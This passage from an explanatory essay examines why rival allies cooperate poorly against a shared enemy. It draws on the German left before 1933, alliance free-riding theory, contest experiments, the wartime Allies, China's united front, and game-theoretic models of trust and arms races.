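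The Communists kept to this ranking after the danger had changed. In September 1930 the Nazis won 18 per cent of the vote and became the second-largest party. The next year the KPD joined them in supporting a referendum to dissolve the parliament of Prussia, Germany's largest state, where the SPD led the government. In the presidential election of 1932, the SPD supported the conservative Paul von Hindenburg to keep Hitler out, while the KPD ran its own leader, Ernst Thälmann, against both. The KPD did call for a united front, but it mostly invited SPD members to join without their leaders, who naturally saw this as an attempt to break up their party.

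Many Communists saw a Nazi victory as part of a continuing struggle, and expected a Nazi government to fail quickly and drive workers towards them. They misjudged both how bad a Nazi victory would be and their own chances afterwards. Daycock, in a study of the two parties, writes that the Communists discovered in 1933 that Hitler's rise meant much more than one "bourgeois" government replacing another. The police arrested thousands of them after the Reichstag fire in February. By July the Nazis had banned every other party, including the SPD.

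Writers still disagree about whether a united front could have stopped Hitler. *Light on German left's infighting before nazi seizure of power*, a book review in the socialist newspaper Morning Star, says unity would have saved millions of lives. Orsag (2023), writing for a socialist group, also thinks workers acting together could have stopped the Nazis. In the November 1932 election, the SPD and KPD together won 37 per cent of the vote, against 33 per cent for the Nazis. They also had a precedent in March 1920, when a general strike helped defeat a right-wing coup within days.

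But the SPD and the Communists together held only 221 of the 584 seats in parliament, and Hitler came to power because Hindenburg appointed him chancellor. To stop Hitler, they would have had to frighten Hindenburg and his advisers or defeat the new government in the streets. About six million Germans were unemployed in 1932, which made a strike much harder to sustain than in 1920, and the army might well have sided with the government. An alliance with the Communists could also have driven moderate voters and parties away from the SPD. The historian Heinrich August Winkler has defended the SPD's decision to tolerate Heinrich Brüning's conservative government in 1930–32 as the lesser evil. Bringing Brüning down would have endangered the SPD's coalition with his party in Prussia, and that coalition gave the SPD control of the country's largest police force.

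The KPD blamed the SPD. *Fascism in Germany* (Blick, 1975) quotes a report on the events of January 1933 by Fritz Heckert, a member of the KPD's Central Committee. Heckert said that a joint mass strike would have hastened fascism's internal crisis if the SPD and the trade unions had agreed to one. He was defending his party's record, and his claim was limited, because he also admitted that the balance of forces had not allowed the workers to seize power.

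By January 1933 a strike probably had at most a small chance of success. An alliance in 1930 or 1931 would have had more time to work, and people willing to look could already see the danger. Trotsky, then in exile, urged German Communists in 1931 to join the Social Democrats against the Nazis. Nobody can show that this would have succeeded. But a party that expects to outlive its enemy's victory will not sacrifice much to prevent it, and the KPD passed up most of its chances to try an alliance.

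### Leaving the danger to others

An ally can fear a danger more than anything else and still contribute little. The economists Olson and Zeckhauser (1966) explained this in *An Economic Theory of Alliances* by treating defence as a public good, which protects every member of an alliance no matter who pays for it.

Olson and Zeckhauser imagined two countries, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis. Suppose a unit of defence costs 6, and on its own Big Atlantis would buy ten units and Little Atlantis four. Once they ally, Big Atlantis's ten units protect both of them. Little Atlantis already has more defence than it was willing to pay for, so it buys none. The alliance ends up with ten units, no more than Big Atlantis would have had alone. If an eleventh unit is worth 5 to Big Atlantis and 3 to Little Atlantis, they should buy it, because it is worth 8 to them together, but neither will pay 6 for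 it alone.

In practice, a country that saves money on defence will put some of the savings back into defence, so the imbalance should be less extreme. Olson and Zeckhauser still expected larger allies to spend a larger share of their income. In 1964 the United States spent 9 per cent of its national product on defence and Luxembourg 1.7 per cent. Across fourteen NATO members, the rank correlation between the size of the economy and the share spent on defence was 0.49, where 1 would be a perfect match. This was statistically significant, but removing a single country can change the result considerably. The correlation falls to 0.36 without the United States and rises to 0.73 without Portugal, a small country that was fighting colonial wars in Africa.

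Olson and Zeckhauser thought that small allies usually had the advantage in bargaining with large ones. The large country loses more if it withholds its own forces, and it gains little by getting a larger contribution from a small partner. It also can't credibly threaten to abandon an ally whose conquest would strengthen the enemy. This gives a weak ally one more reason to bargain before the victory.

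The burden should be more even in an all-out war, when a country may want all the defence it can get. Britain, for example, kept up its war effort between 1941 and 1944 even as American forces grew. Countries also pay more when their forces serve national aims, as Portugal's did in Africa.

The evidence since 1966 is mixed. Boyer (1990), in *A simple and untraditional analysis of western alliance burden‐sharing*, points out that the original model assumes allies don't consult one another, produce defence equally efficiently and share only one public good. An ally that offers bases or foreign aid may therefore contribute more than its military budget shows. Later studies found that the link between size and spending weakened after the 1960s, when NATO began to rely less on the American nuclear threat and more on conventional forces, which do more to protect the country that keeps them. In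 2024 Poland and Estonia both spent a larger share of their income on defence than the United States did. Olson and Zeckhauser had allowed for this, expecting a country on the enemy's border to value defence more highly.

Little Atlantis can free ride only because Big Atlantis will defend against the enemy anyway. If Big Atlantis can't stop the enemy alone but could with Little Atlantis's help, both will be defeated if Little Atlantis holds back. Free riding is therefore most tempting when the danger is serious but one ally can handle it, and much less tempting when each ally knows that its own contribution will decide the outcome.

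Rivals may also hold back to save their strength for the later contest, but fear of a partner can make them arm instead. Olson and Zeckhauser concluded, as Niou and Zeigler did more than fifty years later, that suspicious allies may maintain larger forces than friendly ones but will coordinate them less well. Those forces help against the common enemy only if the allies are willing to send them, and an ally that built up its army because it distrusts its partner has good reason to keep some of its troops at home.

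## What allies do once the common enemy is beaten

An ally that keeps troops at home is guarding against what its partner may do after the victory, and there is some historical basis for this caution. The members of both Roman triumvirates turned on each other not long after taking power together. Britain and France cooperated on economic policy for most of the First World War, then competed for German reparations once they were sure of winning. *Brothers in arms* (Ke, Konrad and Morath, 2013) quotes the writer Laurence Beilenson's conclusion that victorious alliances have tended to break up at the peace table in quarrels over the spoils.

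Some victorious allies have stayed at peace, though examples of broken alliances are easy to find. After beating Napoleon, Britain, Austria, Russia and Prussia quarrelled so badly over Poland and Saxony that in January 1815 Britain and Austria signed a secret treaty with France, their former enemy, against the other two. The four powers settled the dispute within weeks, and none of them fought another until the Crimean War, almost forty years later.

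### Why an alliance can leave its members worse off

In *Olson vs. Coase*, the economists Joan Esteban and József Sákovics (2003) analysed the alliance puzzle, the question of why anyone forms an alliance despite two problems. Allies free ride on each other while they fight the enemy, and if they win, they may use up much of the prize in fighting over it. Because they expect that second fight, they value victory less and put even less effort into the first.

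Ke, Konrad and Morath (2013), in *Alliances in the Shadow of Conflict*, turned the puzzle into a game in which two allies, A and B, compete with a third player, C, for a prize of 450 tokens. Each player decides how many tokens to spend, and nobody gets any back. A side's chance of winning is its share of all the tokens spent, as in a raffle. If C wins, he keeps the whole prize. If the allies win, they can take 225 each or compete for the full 450 in a second raffle, which one ally can usually start even if the other objects.

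In the second contest, each ally does best to spend 112.5 if the other does the same. Each then wins half the time and earns 225 − 112.5 = 112.5 on average. Peaceful sharing would have given each 225, so allies who care only about money should always share.

Suppose the allies will split the prize equally if they win. In the first contest, they then spend 50 tokens between them and C spends 100, so they win one time in three. One more token from A would raise the allies' chance of winning by about 0.44 percentage points. A gets 225 tokens from a victory, so that increase is worth about one token to him, and he has no reason to spend more. It would be worth just as much to B, but A doesn't count B's gain. C also stops when another token would gain him only one token in return, but he spends more than the allies because he would keep the whole prize.

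If the allies know that they will fight each other afterwards, victory is worth only 112.5 to each. By the same reasoning, they spend 18 against C's 72 and win one time in five. Two allies acting as a single player would have spent 112.5, as would C, and won half the time. Free riding therefore cuts their chance of winning from a half to a third, and expecting to fight each other cuts it further, to a fifth.

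The allies would have done at least as well without an alliance. If all three players fought for themselves, each would spend 100 and win a third of the time.

| | A and B spend in all | C spends | Chance that C loses | Average gain for A and for B | Average gain for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No alliance | 200 | 100 | 67% | 50 | 50 |
| Allies who will share | 50 | 100 | 33% | 50 | 200 |
| Allies who will fight | 18 | 72 | 20% | 13.5 | 288 |

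The gains in the table are for two allies that spend equal amounts. C is the main beneficiary of an alliance between A and B, whether or not it lasts. A and B gain nothing from it if they share the prize peacefully, and they lose most of what they could have expected alone if it breaks up.

This harsh result depends on the allies' efforts simply adding up. Real allies can do things together that neither could do alone, such as forcing an enemy to fight on two fronts. The game also has no common threat, because A loses no more if C takes the prize than if B does.

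Allies who are sure they will fall out have almost as much reason to resist a grave common threat as allies who trust each other completely. In this game, the allies' chance of winning is *w*/(*w* + 450), where *w* is how much better off each ally is if they win. Suppose that each ally would lose 1,000 tokens, as well as the prize, if C won. Allies who will share the prize then have a *w* of 1,225 and win 73 per cent of the time, while allies who will fight over it have a *w* of 1,112.5 and win 71 per cent of the time. The expected quarrel lowers their chance by 2 percentage points, compared with 13 when only the prize was at stake.

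### Who fights after winning

Ke, Konrad and Morath had 282 students at the University of Munich play the game for a prize worth €10. Each student played 24 rounds in the same role, either ally or lone player, with new random partners each time. In one version, the allies could split the prize equally. In another, a peaceful split was 70 to 30, and chance decided after the victory which ally got the larger share. In the remaining two versions the split was equal, but each ally had to declare before the first contest whether he meant to share or fight. These declarations were not binding. Only the experimenters saw them in one version, while all three players saw them in the other.

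| Version | Allies who declared they would fight | Allies who chose to fight after winning | Victories that ended in an internal fight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | | 13.6% | 24.0% |
| Shares of 70 and 30 | | 32.6% | 54.5% |
| Equal shares, secret declarations | 19.1% | 16.8% | 27.5% |
| Equal shares, public declarations | 11.1% | 14.4% | 25.4% |

The allies did much better against C than the theory predicts. With equal shares, they won about 48 per cent of the time, rather than the predicted 33 per cent, because they spent far more than people who cared only about money would have. People commonly overspend in such experiments, perhaps because they enjoy winning.

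Allies did worse once they faced each other. None of them should have chosen to fight, but about one in seven did. One was usually enough to start a fight, so a quarter of the victories led to one. Fights would be more common in a larger alliance: if each of five allies had the same one-in-seven chance of starting one, independently of the others, about half of the victories would lead to a fight. Former allies who fought spent an average of 165 tokens each, so they could expect to keep only 60 of the 225 they could have had without fighting.

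Unequal shares more than doubled the rate of fighting, and most of the increase came from the allies who stood to get 30 per cent. These allies gave up 135 tokens each in peace for a contest worth 112.5 at best and about 60 in practice, apparently because they minded their partners getting 315. Joseph Grieco's formula for states that dislike a partner's larger gain fits this behaviour well. In the formula, an ally prefers a fight that leaves both sides with 60 tokens once *k*, the weight it puts on the gap between their gains, is above about 0.42.

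The allies seem to have anticipated the trouble. In the second half of the experiment, those who faced an equal split spent roughly 54 tokens on the first contest. Those who faced a 70–30 split spent about 17 fewer and won less often, in about 42 per cent of rounds.

An ally who had spent 50 tokens more than his partner against C was about 5 percentage points more likely to start a fight afterwards, and internal fights were more intense when the two had contributed unequally. Ke and colleagues suggest that the ally who spent more may have felt he had earned the prize, wanted to punish his partner for shirking, or hoped to win back what he had spent.

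They conclude that allies reject a division that doesn't match their relative strength. This is plausible, but their experiment can't distinguish it from a simple dislike of inequality, because the two allies were always equally strong in the second contest. If one had been much stronger, an equal split might have caused trouble instead. Governments choosing terms for an unequal alliance need to know which explanation is right.

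### Whether former allies go easier on each other

*Brothers in arms* tests whether people who have won together treat each other better than strangers would, but its results differ between the working paper and the published article.

For the working paper, the same three economists ran sessions in Munich in 2010 in which 240 students played 12 rounds. This time the allies could not choose how to divide the prize. One group of 72 students knew that victorious allies would split it equally, and another 72 knew they would have to compete for it. A third group of 72 shared a prize twice as large and spent about twice as much, which shows that the players did respond to money. The last 24 students played the two-player contest as strangers, with no common enemy beforehand.

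In those sessions, allies who expected to fight each other spent about as much against C as allies who would share. Each ally spent around 16 per cent of the prize and C, the lone player, about 31 per cent, so the two sides were nearly even. Once C was beaten, former allies fought each other about as hard as strangers did. In the last six rounds, the two players together spent 76 per cent of the prize's value if they had been allies and 80 per cent if they had not, a difference that was not statistically significant.

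In the published article, by contrast, former allies fought harder than strangers, and allies who expected this put less into the common fight. According to the Max Planck Society's press release, *Once the conflict is over, solidarity in alliances goes out of the window* (2012), even allies who were going to share peacefully together spent only half as much as the lone player.

Results that change this much between versions of a paper deserve less confidence than either version would alone. The published article and the experiment with unequal shares support the claim that expecting a later quarrel weakens an alliance, while the working paper is evidence against it. But neither version found that fighting side by side made allies gentler with each other. In the working paper, 37.5 per cent of former allies said they had tried to keep spending low for both players' sake, compared with 16.7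 per cent of strangers, but this goodwill barely affected what they spent. In the early rounds, allies whose partners had spent heavily against C even spent more against those partners afterwards. They seem to have taken that earlier spending as a warning of how hard their partners would fight.

There seems to be no direct replication of either experiment. The journal version of the experiment on shares and promises (Ke, Konrad and Morath, 2015) has the same main findings as the working paper. In a later study, *How alliances form and conflict ensues* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2024), players could choose friends and rivals and then gang up on a victim. The rules divide the victim's resources evenly among the attackers, so the study can't show what happens when attackers have to divide the spoils themselves.

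### Agreements and bare promises

The Max Planck Society's release recommends that allies agree before the conflict on how to divide the prize. But in the other experiment, allies who could publicly promise to share fought just as often as those who had promised nothing.

The two findings are compatible. In *Brothers in arms*, the allies who shared equally had made no agreement. The experimenters divided the prize for them, and neither ally could contest the division. Allies who promised to share could still fight, and they faced no penalty for breaking their word. A promise adds little by itself, but agreeing beforehand is good advice if the allies can bind themselves or if neither would gain by breaking the agreement.

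A public promise to share can even help a player who plans to break it. When declarations were public, about 10 per cent of victorious allies promised to share and then chose to fight. When declarations were secret, and so could not influence anyone, about 6 per cent did. Some players presumably made the public promise to keep their partner spending against C, since allies spent about 31 tokens less when their partner openly announced that he would fight.

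Even in the secret version, 86 per cent of victorious allies did what they had said they would, but fighting was no less common than without the declarations. The high figure therefore does not show that the declarations kept the peace. Non-aggression pacts raise the same problem. If two governments sign one and stay at peace, the pact may have restrained them, or they may have signed because neither wanted to attack.

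The students were anonymous and changed partners every round, so breaking a promise could not damage anyone's reputation. Governments are not anonymous, so a public promise may bind them somewhat more. Hitler still broke his pact with Stalin, attacking the Soviet Union less than two years after the two had signed it and divided Poland.

### Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union

Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union fought Germany together from 1941 to 1945, but by the end of 1947 their alliance had given way to the Cold War. Their officials had thought about the aftermath from early on. In January 1941, two American officers preparing for staff talks with Britain, which would be a friendlier partner than the Soviet Union, wrote that "never absent from British minds are their postwar interests" and that Americans should protect their own.

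By the end of the war, the United States had sent the Soviet Union about $11 billion in aid, including some 400,000 trucks and jeeps. Most of it arrived after the Red Army had won at Stalingrad in early 1943, so it did less to save the Soviet Union from collapse than to speed up its advance. The trucks helped the Red Army destroy the German army and move into Poland and Hungary.

The Soviet Union wanted its allies to send troops to Europe more than it wanted their trucks. In June 1942 Washington and Moscow announced that they agreed it was urgent to open a second front there that year, although Britain privately told the Soviet government that it could not promise one. The Western Allies landed in North Africa in November 1942 and in Italy in 1943, but not in northern France until June 1944. They had a good excuse, since they were short of landing craft and a failed landing would have helped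 nobody. But the delay left Soviet soldiers to do most of the fighting against Germany. Ke and colleagues quote the political scientist Harvey Starr, who wrote that the Russians believed their allies had conspired to leave the human cost of the war to them.

Britain and the United States each lost fewer than half a million people, while the Soviet Union lost about 27 million. In laboratory experiments, the ally who had contributed more was more likely to reject a peaceful division, and Stalin cited his country's losses to justify claiming a large share of Europe. However, he had asked for his 1941 frontiers in his country's first winter of the war, before most of those people died, so resentment can't be the whole explanation.

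When the three leaders met at Yalta in February 1945, the Red Army held most of Poland and was within about 65 kilometres of Berlin. Stalin agreed there to enter the war against Japan two or three months after Germany's defeat, in return for territory and for rights in Manchuria. He declared war on 8 August, three months to the day after the German surrender. He also agreed at Yalta to free elections in Poland, but the Polish Communists rigged the election they held in January 1947.

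Stalin gained by keeping the first promise and would have lost by keeping the second, since a freely elected Polish government would probably have been hostile to him. Admiral William Leahy, Roosevelt's chief of staff, complained at Yalta that the wording on Poland was so elastic that the Russians could stretch it to Washington without technically breaking it. Tighter wording would have made the breach more obvious, but nobody could have enforced it. The Yugoslav Communist Milovan Djilas recalled Stalin telling him in 1945 that whoever occupied a territory also imposed his own social system on it.

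An earlier bargain held up better because it matched where each side's armies were. In October 1944, Churchill and Stalin agreed privately that Britain would have 90 per cent of the influence in Greece and the Soviet Union 90 per cent in Romania. The Greeks and Romanians had no say. When British troops fought the Communist-led resistance in Athens that December, Stalin did not intervene. A few months later he forced a Communist-dominated government on Romania, and Churchill found it hard to protest.

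In the spring of 1945, Churchill had his military planners study an attack on the Soviet forces in Europe to get better terms for Poland. The planners found that the Red Army greatly outnumbered the forces available to them, and his chiefs of staff expected a long war with an uncertain outcome. The Americans wanted to bring their army home and finish the war with Japan. Neither the Western Allies nor the Soviet Union could remove the other without unacceptable losses, so they broke up their coalition without fighting. In 1946 Soviet troops stayed in northern Iran past the agreed withdrawal date, then left under American pressure. In March 1947 President Truman asked Congress for money to protect Greece and Turkey from Communism, and that summer the Soviet Union turned down American aid under the Marshall Plan and made its satellites do the same.

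The United States also broke a promise to Britain, though the two stayed allies. In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed in writing that their countries would keep working together on atomic energy after Japan's defeat. Few American officials knew about the document. In 1946 Congress passed a law that ended this cooperation, and Britain had to develop its own bomb, which it tested in 1952. The alliance survived because the two countries had a new common adversary by then and no wish to fight each other.

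### Who gained from the wartime alliance

The coalition was clearly worth joining for Britain. Britain could not have beaten Germany alone, and might eventually have had to accept peace on Hitler's terms. It ended the war deeply in debt and weaker than its partners, and soon lost most of its empire, but this was much better than a German victory.

The Soviet Union had even more to lose, because Germany planned to starve or expel tens of millions of people in the east. The Soviet government survived and came to dominate half of Europe, although its own country was in ruins. The United States faced the least danger of the three and gained the most power. It suffered few losses compared with its allies and was by far the richest country in the world in 1945.

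Poland is the hard case because its soldiers had fought Germany since the first day of the war, yet its allies let the Soviet Union keep the eastern part of the country. In July 1945, Britain and the United States also withdrew recognition from the Polish government in exile. But the German occupation had killed between five and six million Polish citizens, about half of them Jews, and most of those still alive would have been worse off if it had continued than they were under Communist rule. Most Poles therefore still had reason to want their coalition to win.

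A farsighted Western government would still have helped the Soviet Union in 1941, when a Soviet collapse might have let Germany win the war. The case for aid was weaker by the summer of 1944. The Western Allies were ashore in France, the Red Army had driven the Germans from most Soviet territory, and more aid did less to prevent a German victory than to strengthen Stalin's position after the war. That August, Soviet forces halted outside Warsaw while the Germans crushed a Polish rising. Stalin refused for weeks to let Western aircraft supplying the Poles land at Soviet bases. The American diplomat George Kennan later argued that this was the moment to make Moscow choose between changing its policy and losing Western support.

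By slowing the Red Army, Kennan's proposal would have lengthened the war and killed more Western soldiers and more people in German camps. Washington also still wanted Soviet help against Japan. But Kennan's general point seems right. An ally should reconsider its help as the common enemy weakens, because the help then adds less to the ally's own safety, while it may affect the later balance of power as much as ever.

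### The Chinese Nationalists and Communists

The Chinese Nationalists and Communists had allied once before, from 1923, against the warlords who controlled much of the country. In April 1927, with that campaign going well, the Nationalist leader Chiang Kai-shek turned on the Communists in Shanghai, and his forces killed thousands of them over the following months. Each party therefore knew from experience that the other might turn on it after a shared victory.

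By 1936 Chiang had driven the Communists into a poor region of the north-west and was planning a final campaign against them. Japan had occupied Manchuria since 1931 and was pushing further south, but Chiang wanted to beat his domestic enemies first. In December, two of his own generals detained him in the city of Xi'an to make him stop the civil war and resist Japan. They released him after two weeks, apparently after he gave a verbal promise. The parties concluded their agreement after Japan launched a full-scale invasion in July 1937.

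The Communists agreed to stop confiscating landlords' land and to put their troops under the national government. The government recognized about 45,000 of these troops as the Eighth Route Army and later formed Communist guerrillas further south into the New Fourth Army. Both armies kept their own Communist officers, which mattered more than anything the parties said about unity because it left each party able to fight the other.

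The Nationalists did far more of the fighting against Japan than the Communists. They lost many of their best troops at Shanghai in 1937 and went on to fight most of the large battles. By the two parties' own counts, the Nationalists had more than three million soldiers dead, wounded or missing by 1945, and the Communists had fewer than 600,000. The Communists launched a major offensive in 1940, but the Japanese took terrible revenge on the villages that supported it, and afterwards the Communists relied mainly on guerrilla warfare. They also organized the countryside behind the Japanese lines, which the Nationalist government could no longer reach.

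The alliance began to break down long before Japan was defeated. In October 1940 Communist troops defeated a larger Nationalist force in Jiangsu province. The Nationalists ordered the Communist New Fourth Army to move north of the Yangtze River. In January 1941, while its headquarters and about 9,000 soldiers were on the march, a much larger Nationalist force surrounded them and killed or captured most of them. Each party blamed the other. Chiang declared the New Fourth Army disbanded, but the Communists rebuilt it. He also stopped paying Communist troops and tightened a blockade of their main base.

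A common enemy can keep rivals from destroying each other even when they barely cooperate. China's Nationalists and Communists hardly worked together after 1941, but neither side formally ended the united front, and each helped the other by staying in the war. Chiang depended on the Soviet Union for weapons and could not risk looking as if he preferred fighting Chinese to fighting Japanese. The Communists still needed him to tie down a large part of the Japanese army.

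The Communists gained far more from those years. According to their own figures, their party grew from about 40,000 members in 1937 to 1.2 million in 1945, and their regular army from well under 100,000 soldiers to around 900,000. They governed areas with more than 90 million people. The Nationalists still had the larger army and American support, but inflation and corruption had undermined their government, and they had lost several hundred thousand soldiers in a Japanese offensive in 1944.

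After Japan surrendered in August 1945, the Nationalists and Communists raced to take over the territory it had held. American ships and aircraft moved Nationalist troops to the north and east, while Soviet forces in Manchuria let the Communists take captured Japanese weapons. Meanwhile, Mao Zedong, the Communist leader, spent six weeks negotiating with Chiang. On 10 October they publicly promised to avoid civil war and work towards a democratic government. Like the public promises in Munich, this one gave neither of them a reason to keep it.

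The American general George Marshall arrived in December 1945 to mediate and arranged a ceasefire the next month. In February the two sides agreed to reduce their forces over eighteen months to a single national army of fifty Nationalist divisions and ten Communist ones. This was a serious attempt at detailed terms that might have held. But the Communists would have given up most of their protection to a government that had massacred them in 1927, while the Nationalists feared sharing power with a party that still had its own army. Each wanted the other to take the dangerous step first. By the summer they were fighting across the country.

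### Whether the united front was worth joining

The alliance benefited the Communists. It stopped a campaign that might have destroyed them, and the war gave them time and territory in which to grow. Mao told Japanese visitors in 1964 that his party could not have taken power without the Japanese invasion. He was being provocative, but many historians agree that the invasion was at least a major cause of his victory.

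Whether Chiang was right to ally with the Communists depends on what else he could have done. Judged by its result, the alliance looks like a mistake, because it brought him limited military help and saved the rival that later drove him off the mainland. But most of the damage to his government came from the Japanese invasion, which would have gone ahead without the alliance. If he had continued the civil war in 1937, he might have faced another mutiny and lost Soviet aid while Japan was attacking him. He could have made peace with Japan, but his Nationalist colleague Wang Jingwei did that and became a Japanese puppet, heading a government set up in occupied Nanjing in 1940.

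Chiang might have done better with different terms. In December 1936 the Communists were weak enough to concede a lot, although they would hardly have surrendered their army to him after 1927. A firm boundary between the two sides' areas would have been more realistic, but hard to maintain behind Japanese lines, where Chiang had few troops. He could also have risked fewer of his best soldiers at Shanghai. That would have preserved his strength for the later fight with the Communists, but it would have meant fighting Japan less hard in the meantime.

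The two wartime coalitions ended differently partly because of what the victors had to divide. In Europe each side could keep the countries its armies already held, and a war for the rest looked ruinous. The Chinese parties each claimed to be the rightful government of the whole country, and in 1946 each had some reason to think it could win.

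## How distrust blocks useful cooperation

The Chinese parties had good reason to distrust each other in 1946. But distrust can also keep rivals apart when neither intends harm and both would gain by working together.

### How much trust cooperation needs

The political scientist Andrew Kydd treats trust as a probability in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), which makes it possible to calculate how much trust a rival needs in order to cooperate. Suppose two kings in an assurance game must each decide whether to send an army against an invader. Each gets 4 if both march and 2 if neither does. If only one marches, he gets 0 and the other gets 3.

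Let *t* be the probability that the neighbour will march. A king can expect 4*t* if he marches and 3*t* + 2(1 − *t*), or 2 + *t*, if he stays at home. He should march if 4*t* is more than 2 + *t*, that is, if *t* is above 2/3. If he thinks his neighbour has a 60 per cent chance of marching, he should stay at home.

The threshold depends on how much a king loses from each of two mistakes. If he trusts a neighbour who then stays at home, he gets 0 instead of 2 and loses 2. If he distrusts a neighbour who would have marched, he gets 3 instead of 4 and loses 1. He needs to be at least 2/3 sure that his neighbour will march, which is the first loss divided by the sum of both.

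A graver threat can lower this threshold or raise it.

| | Both march | Stay while the other marches | Neither marches | March alone | Trust needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original threat | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Failing together is worse | 4 | 3 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Marching alone is worse too | 4 | 3 | 0.5 | −4 | 0.82 |

In the second row, the invader will ruin both kings if neither resists, so a king who marches alone has little more to lose. In the third, the king who marches alone also loses his army, and his neighbour can take whatever the invader leaves. A plague may resemble the second row, because a king who sends doctors in vain is not much worse off than one who sends none. An invasion is more likely to resemble the third. *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2019) also finds a mixed effect in a bargaining game, where making conflict more damaging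 does not always make it less likely.

Kydd defines trust as the belief that the other side would rather return cooperation than exploit it. A well-meaning king may still stay at home because he doubts his neighbour's intentions. If a king thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that his neighbour means well, and a 75 per cent chance that a well-meaning neighbour will trust him enough to march, he can put the chance of help at only 60 per cent. Each king therefore has to guess what the other believes about him.

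### How a small fear can spread

*Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) shows how such guesses can ruin cooperation between two governments that are both very probably peaceful. It builds on the economist Thomas Schelling's argument about a householder with a gun who meets an armed burglar at night. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to.

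In their model, two governments decide at the same moment whether to build a new weapon. If neither builds, each gets 0. A government that builds pays a cost *c*, which only it knows, and gains *µ* if the other doesn't build. A government that doesn't build loses *d* if the other does. If *p* is the chance that the other will build, a government should build when

*c* < (1 − *p*)*µ* + *pd*

Suppose, for illustration, that *µ* is 4, *d* is 100, and costs are spread evenly between 0 and 80. Only the 5 per cent of governments with costs below 4 will build whatever the other government does. The remaining 95 per cent would most like nobody to build.

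But every government knows that it may be facing one of the 5 per cent. With *p* at 0.05, the right-hand side of the formula comes to 8.8, so governments with costs between 4 and 8.8 should build too. They are nearly hostile, meaning a slight fear is enough to make them arm. Now 11 per cent of governments will build, which gives those with costs up to 14.6 a reason to build as well.

| Step | Governments that build have costs below | Share that build |
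|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 5% |
| 2 | 8.8 | 11% |
| 3 | 14.6 | 18% |
| 4 | 21.5 | 27% |
| 5 | 29.8 | 37% |
| 6 | 39.7 | 50% |
| 7 | 51.7 | 65% |
| 8 | 66.0 | 82% |
| 9 | 80 (everyone) | 100% |

A government can reason through all these steps before anyone has built anything. By the last step, even a government that would have to pay 80 for the weapon builds it.

The result requires every government to prefer building the weapon to being the only one without it, so the highest possible cost must be less than *d*. Each government's cost must be known only to itself and unrelated to the other's. There must also be enough governments at each level of cost for the fear to spread to those with higher costs. Baliga and Sjöström call this the multiplier condition, and it requires the share of governments with costs below *c* to be at least *c*/*d* for every possible *c*. An even spread of costs meets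 this condition.

Suppose instead that 5 per cent of governments have costs below 4 and all the others have costs between 40 and 80. The hostile governments build, which raises the cut-off to 8.8, but no government has a cost between 4 and 40, so no others need to react. The chain can stop there, and about 90 per cent of pairs can stay unarmed. It can also stop if everyone knows one government's cost and that cost is high enough. The other government then has little to fear, so it has little reason to build unless it is hostile. When hostile governments are rare, the first can usually risk staying unarmed.

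Real governments may not follow nine steps of reasoning, or expect their rivals to. That could keep some of them from arming, since a government that stops after the second step will arm only if its cost is below 8.8. But a government can also decide to arm without following the whole argument, just by thinking, "They may be afraid of us, so we had better be ready."

### When talk can stop it

The game theorist Robert Aumann argued in 1990 that talking might not help in assurance games. A king who plans to stay at home gets 3 if his neighbour marches and 2 if his neighbour stays at home, so he wants his neighbour to march. A king who plans to march wants the same thing. Either king would therefore promise to march, and his neighbour would learn nothing from the promise.

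In Baliga and Sjöström's model, each government sends one of two messages, Dove or Hawk, before it decides whether to build a weapon. Governments are very tough, fairly tough or normal, and the very tough have the lowest costs of building it. Normal governments honestly say Dove. The very tough also say Dove, because they want their rivals to stay unarmed. Only the fairly tough say Hawk. They are willing to leave the weapon unbuilt if the other side does, but most of all they want to know what the other side will do.

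If both governments say Hawk, each learns that the other is tough but not hostile, and neither builds. If one says Hawk and the other says Dove, both build. If both say Dove, normal governments don't build and very tough ones do.

In the example above, very tough governments have costs below about 15, fairly tough ones between 15 and 29, and normal ones above 29. After two Dove messages, each government knows that the other is not fairly tough. The chance that the other is very tough is then about 23 per cent, so a government builds only if its cost is below 26. Normal governments all have costs above that level, so fear of a very tough rival does not lead them to build.

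With talk, the chance that neither government arms rises from zero to about 44 per cent. In another 24 per cent of cases, a very tough government arms against a normal one that believed it. If *µ* were only 0.4, so that one government in 200 would always arm, the chance that neither arms would be about 73 per cent, and it would approach certainty as such governments became rarer.

This solution works only if both sides read the messages in the same way, and either side may ignore them. Talk also can't help in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side prefers to arm whatever the other does. But the model suggests that harsh words can be more reassuring than friendly ones. Baliga and Sjöström's example of a Hawk is Ronald Reagan, who called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" in 1983 and later reached successful arms agreements with it. Their example of a false Dove is Hitler, who agreed in 1935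 to limit the German fleet to 35 per cent of the British one but did not intend to keep the agreement.

### Signals an exploiter would not send

A government that cannot reassure a rival with words can try a costly signal. In Kydd's model, two players meet twice, and the first meeting matters less than the second. A player's actions in the first meeting can show what kind of player it is.

Suppose a trustworthy player gets 4 when both cooperate and 3 when it exploits the other, as above. An exploiter gets 3 when both cooperate and 4 when it exploits the other. Each player thinks there is a 1/3 chance that the other is trustworthy, which is too low for cooperation in a single meeting. Let *z* be the size of the first meeting relative to the second. The table shows a player's expected total payoff from both meetings if everyone takes cooperation in the first as proof of trustworthiness.

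| *z* | Trustworthy player cooperates first | Trustworthy player defects first | Exploiter cooperates first | Exploiter defects first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.93 | 2.47 | 2.87 | 2.53 |
| 0.5 | 3.33 | 3.17 | 3.17 | 3.33 |
| 1.0 | 4.00 | 4.33 | 3.67 | 4.67 |

When *z* is 0.2, an exploiter gains by cooperating at first and betraying its partner when more is at stake, so its early cooperation doesn't show that it can be trusted. When *z* is 1, even a trustworthy player is afraid to go first. A *z* of 0.5 is the only value at which the trustworthy player cooperates and the exploiter does not.

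With these payoffs, the signal separates the two kinds of player when

2*t*/(2 − *t*) < *z* < 2*t*/(2 − 3*t*)

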